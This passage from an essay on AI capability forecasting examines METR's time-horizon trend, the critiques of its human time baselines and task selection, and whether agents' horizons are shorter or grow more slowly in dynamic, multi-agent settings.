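If agents' horizons are shorter by a constant factor in dynamic, multi-agent settings than on METR's tasks, agents will reach any given horizon in those settings after a fixed delay. Suppose the factor is ten, which is about 3.3 doublings. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the delay would be about 12 months.

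A slower pace costs more time every year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, while one that doubles every 7.2 months grows about 3.2-fold. The gap between them therefore widens by a factor of about 3.2 each year. The table compares the two cases, starting from a horizon of 20 hours on METR's tasks:

| Time from now | METR's tasks | Ten times shorter, same pace | Same start, half the pace |
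|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20 hours | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| 1 year | 200 hours | 20 hours | 63 hours |
| 2 years | 2,000 hours | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| 3 years | 20,500 hours | 2,050 hours | 640 hours |

A test today would find a large gap in the first case and none in the second, but after three years agents would be further behind in the second. A forecaster can't tell which case applies from a single comparison of scores, even a careful one.

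Kwa and colleagues make the same point about their own forecast. They estimated that going from o1's horizon of 39 minutes to a month of human work would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the pace they assumed. If the true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

The level of performance does vary widely between kinds of work. METR's January 2026 note puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software. At the 3.6-month doubling time, that is a delay of about 19 to 24 months. METR attributes the gap to weaknesses such as poor perception, so it doesn't measure how much changing conditions or other agents reduce performance.

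There is less evidence about the pace of progress on tasks that involve another agent, but τ²-bench's telephone tasks suggest that it can be fast. Newer models have almost closed the gap between their scores with a simulated customer and their scores alone, so scores with the customer must have risen faster. However, the customer was cooperative, and developers could practise on similar tasks as often as they liked.

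Progress may also be slower on tasks that are harder for models to practice. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by trial and error. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Negotiations with real suppliers, for example, are slow to repeat and hard to grade. Developers can simulate them, but the gains may depend on how realistic the simulated suppliers are.

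### The dispute over METR's trend

Some critics doubt that METR measures the pace of progress correctly even for software. In the most thorough critique, *Against the METR graph* (Transformer, an outlet that covers AI), Witkin argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph.

Witkin argues that METR's main result should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, because those tasks are more realistic. That would have given readers a better idea of how well the models performed. But the messier tasks were also longer, so messiness explains only part of the low scores, and low scores are compatible with fast progress.

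Witkin's criticism of the human times is more serious. METR had about three successful attempts per task, many by people from its staff's professional network. It paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for speed, and they lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. On a few real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Human times that are too long would inflate the measured horizons.

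Witkin argues that the error is probably larger on long tasks, where expertise saves the most time. This answers the common reply that an error of the same proportion on every task would change the measured horizon but not how fast it grows. Suppose METR's figures show the horizon growing from 10 minutes to 10 hours over three years, a 60-fold increase, or one doubling about every six months. If an expert could do the 10-hour tasks in two hours but still needed 10 minutes for the short ones, the true increase would be 12-fold, or one doubling about every ten months.

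METR's own results show that such errors can matter. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect the time estimates supplied with SWE-bench caused the difference. METR's contractors typically took 33 minutes on four tasks estimated to take less than 15, while the estimates for two longer tasks were about right. Underestimating the times for only the easy tasks makes progress look faster than it is.

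*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, suggests that errors in METR's human times have little effect on the trend. It allowed for failed human attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and tasks whose times METR had only estimated. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting failed attempts made them 28% to 47% longer, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

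The reanalysis answers much of Witkin's argument about the trend, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to its more skilled people. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong. The reanalysis also doesn't deal with memorized answers. Witkin was able to check 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. If newer models have memorized more of these answers than older models had, some of the measured progress is not real.

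The choice of tasks also affects the measured pace of progress. When METR (2026) updated its task set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. According to its January note, METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, which could bias the selection. If replacing some software tasks with others can shorten the doubling time by 18%, a set of dynamic or multi-agent tasks could produce a noticeably different doubling time.

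Successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a constant link between human time and difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Many of the tasks in METR's comparison of messier and tidier work fall within that 2-to-30-minute range, so equal gains on the two kinds of task there don't guarantee equal gains on tasks that take a day.

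A more basic objection is that the time a task takes people may be the wrong measure of difficulty for AI. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* uses horizon length as its main example of the "largely unwarranted confidence" that it says fills discussion of AI timelines. METR's note acknowledges many limits on what a horizon means but still defends the long-run trend for software and research tasks. That is reasonable on the evidence so far, since the trend has survived several checks within software and none of the critics has shown that it is much slower there.

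### Longer tasks in the 2026 update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than 12 times the lower. With estimates this uncertain, a tenfold gap between solo and multi-agent work would be hard to detect unless the same tasks were run in both solo and multi-agent versions.

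In November, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), in one test of judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

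These tests cover work that a program can't score, one of the main things missing from the 2025 tasks. But an agent can design an evaluation or grade an argument alone, in an environment that doesn't change. Newsroom America mentions no new tasks with changing environments or other agents. Unless METR's new set contains many such tasks, the 3.6-month doubling time measures progress on solo work, as the earlier figures did.

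This limitation matters more as horizons get longer, because longer jobs leave more time for something relevant to change. Most human projects that last months also require collaboration, according to METR's January note, but all of METR's tasks up to then were self-contained. In the note, METR considers whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI system could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job independently. METR's data couldn't distinguish between the two because none of its tasks involved a back-and-forth exchange with a person.
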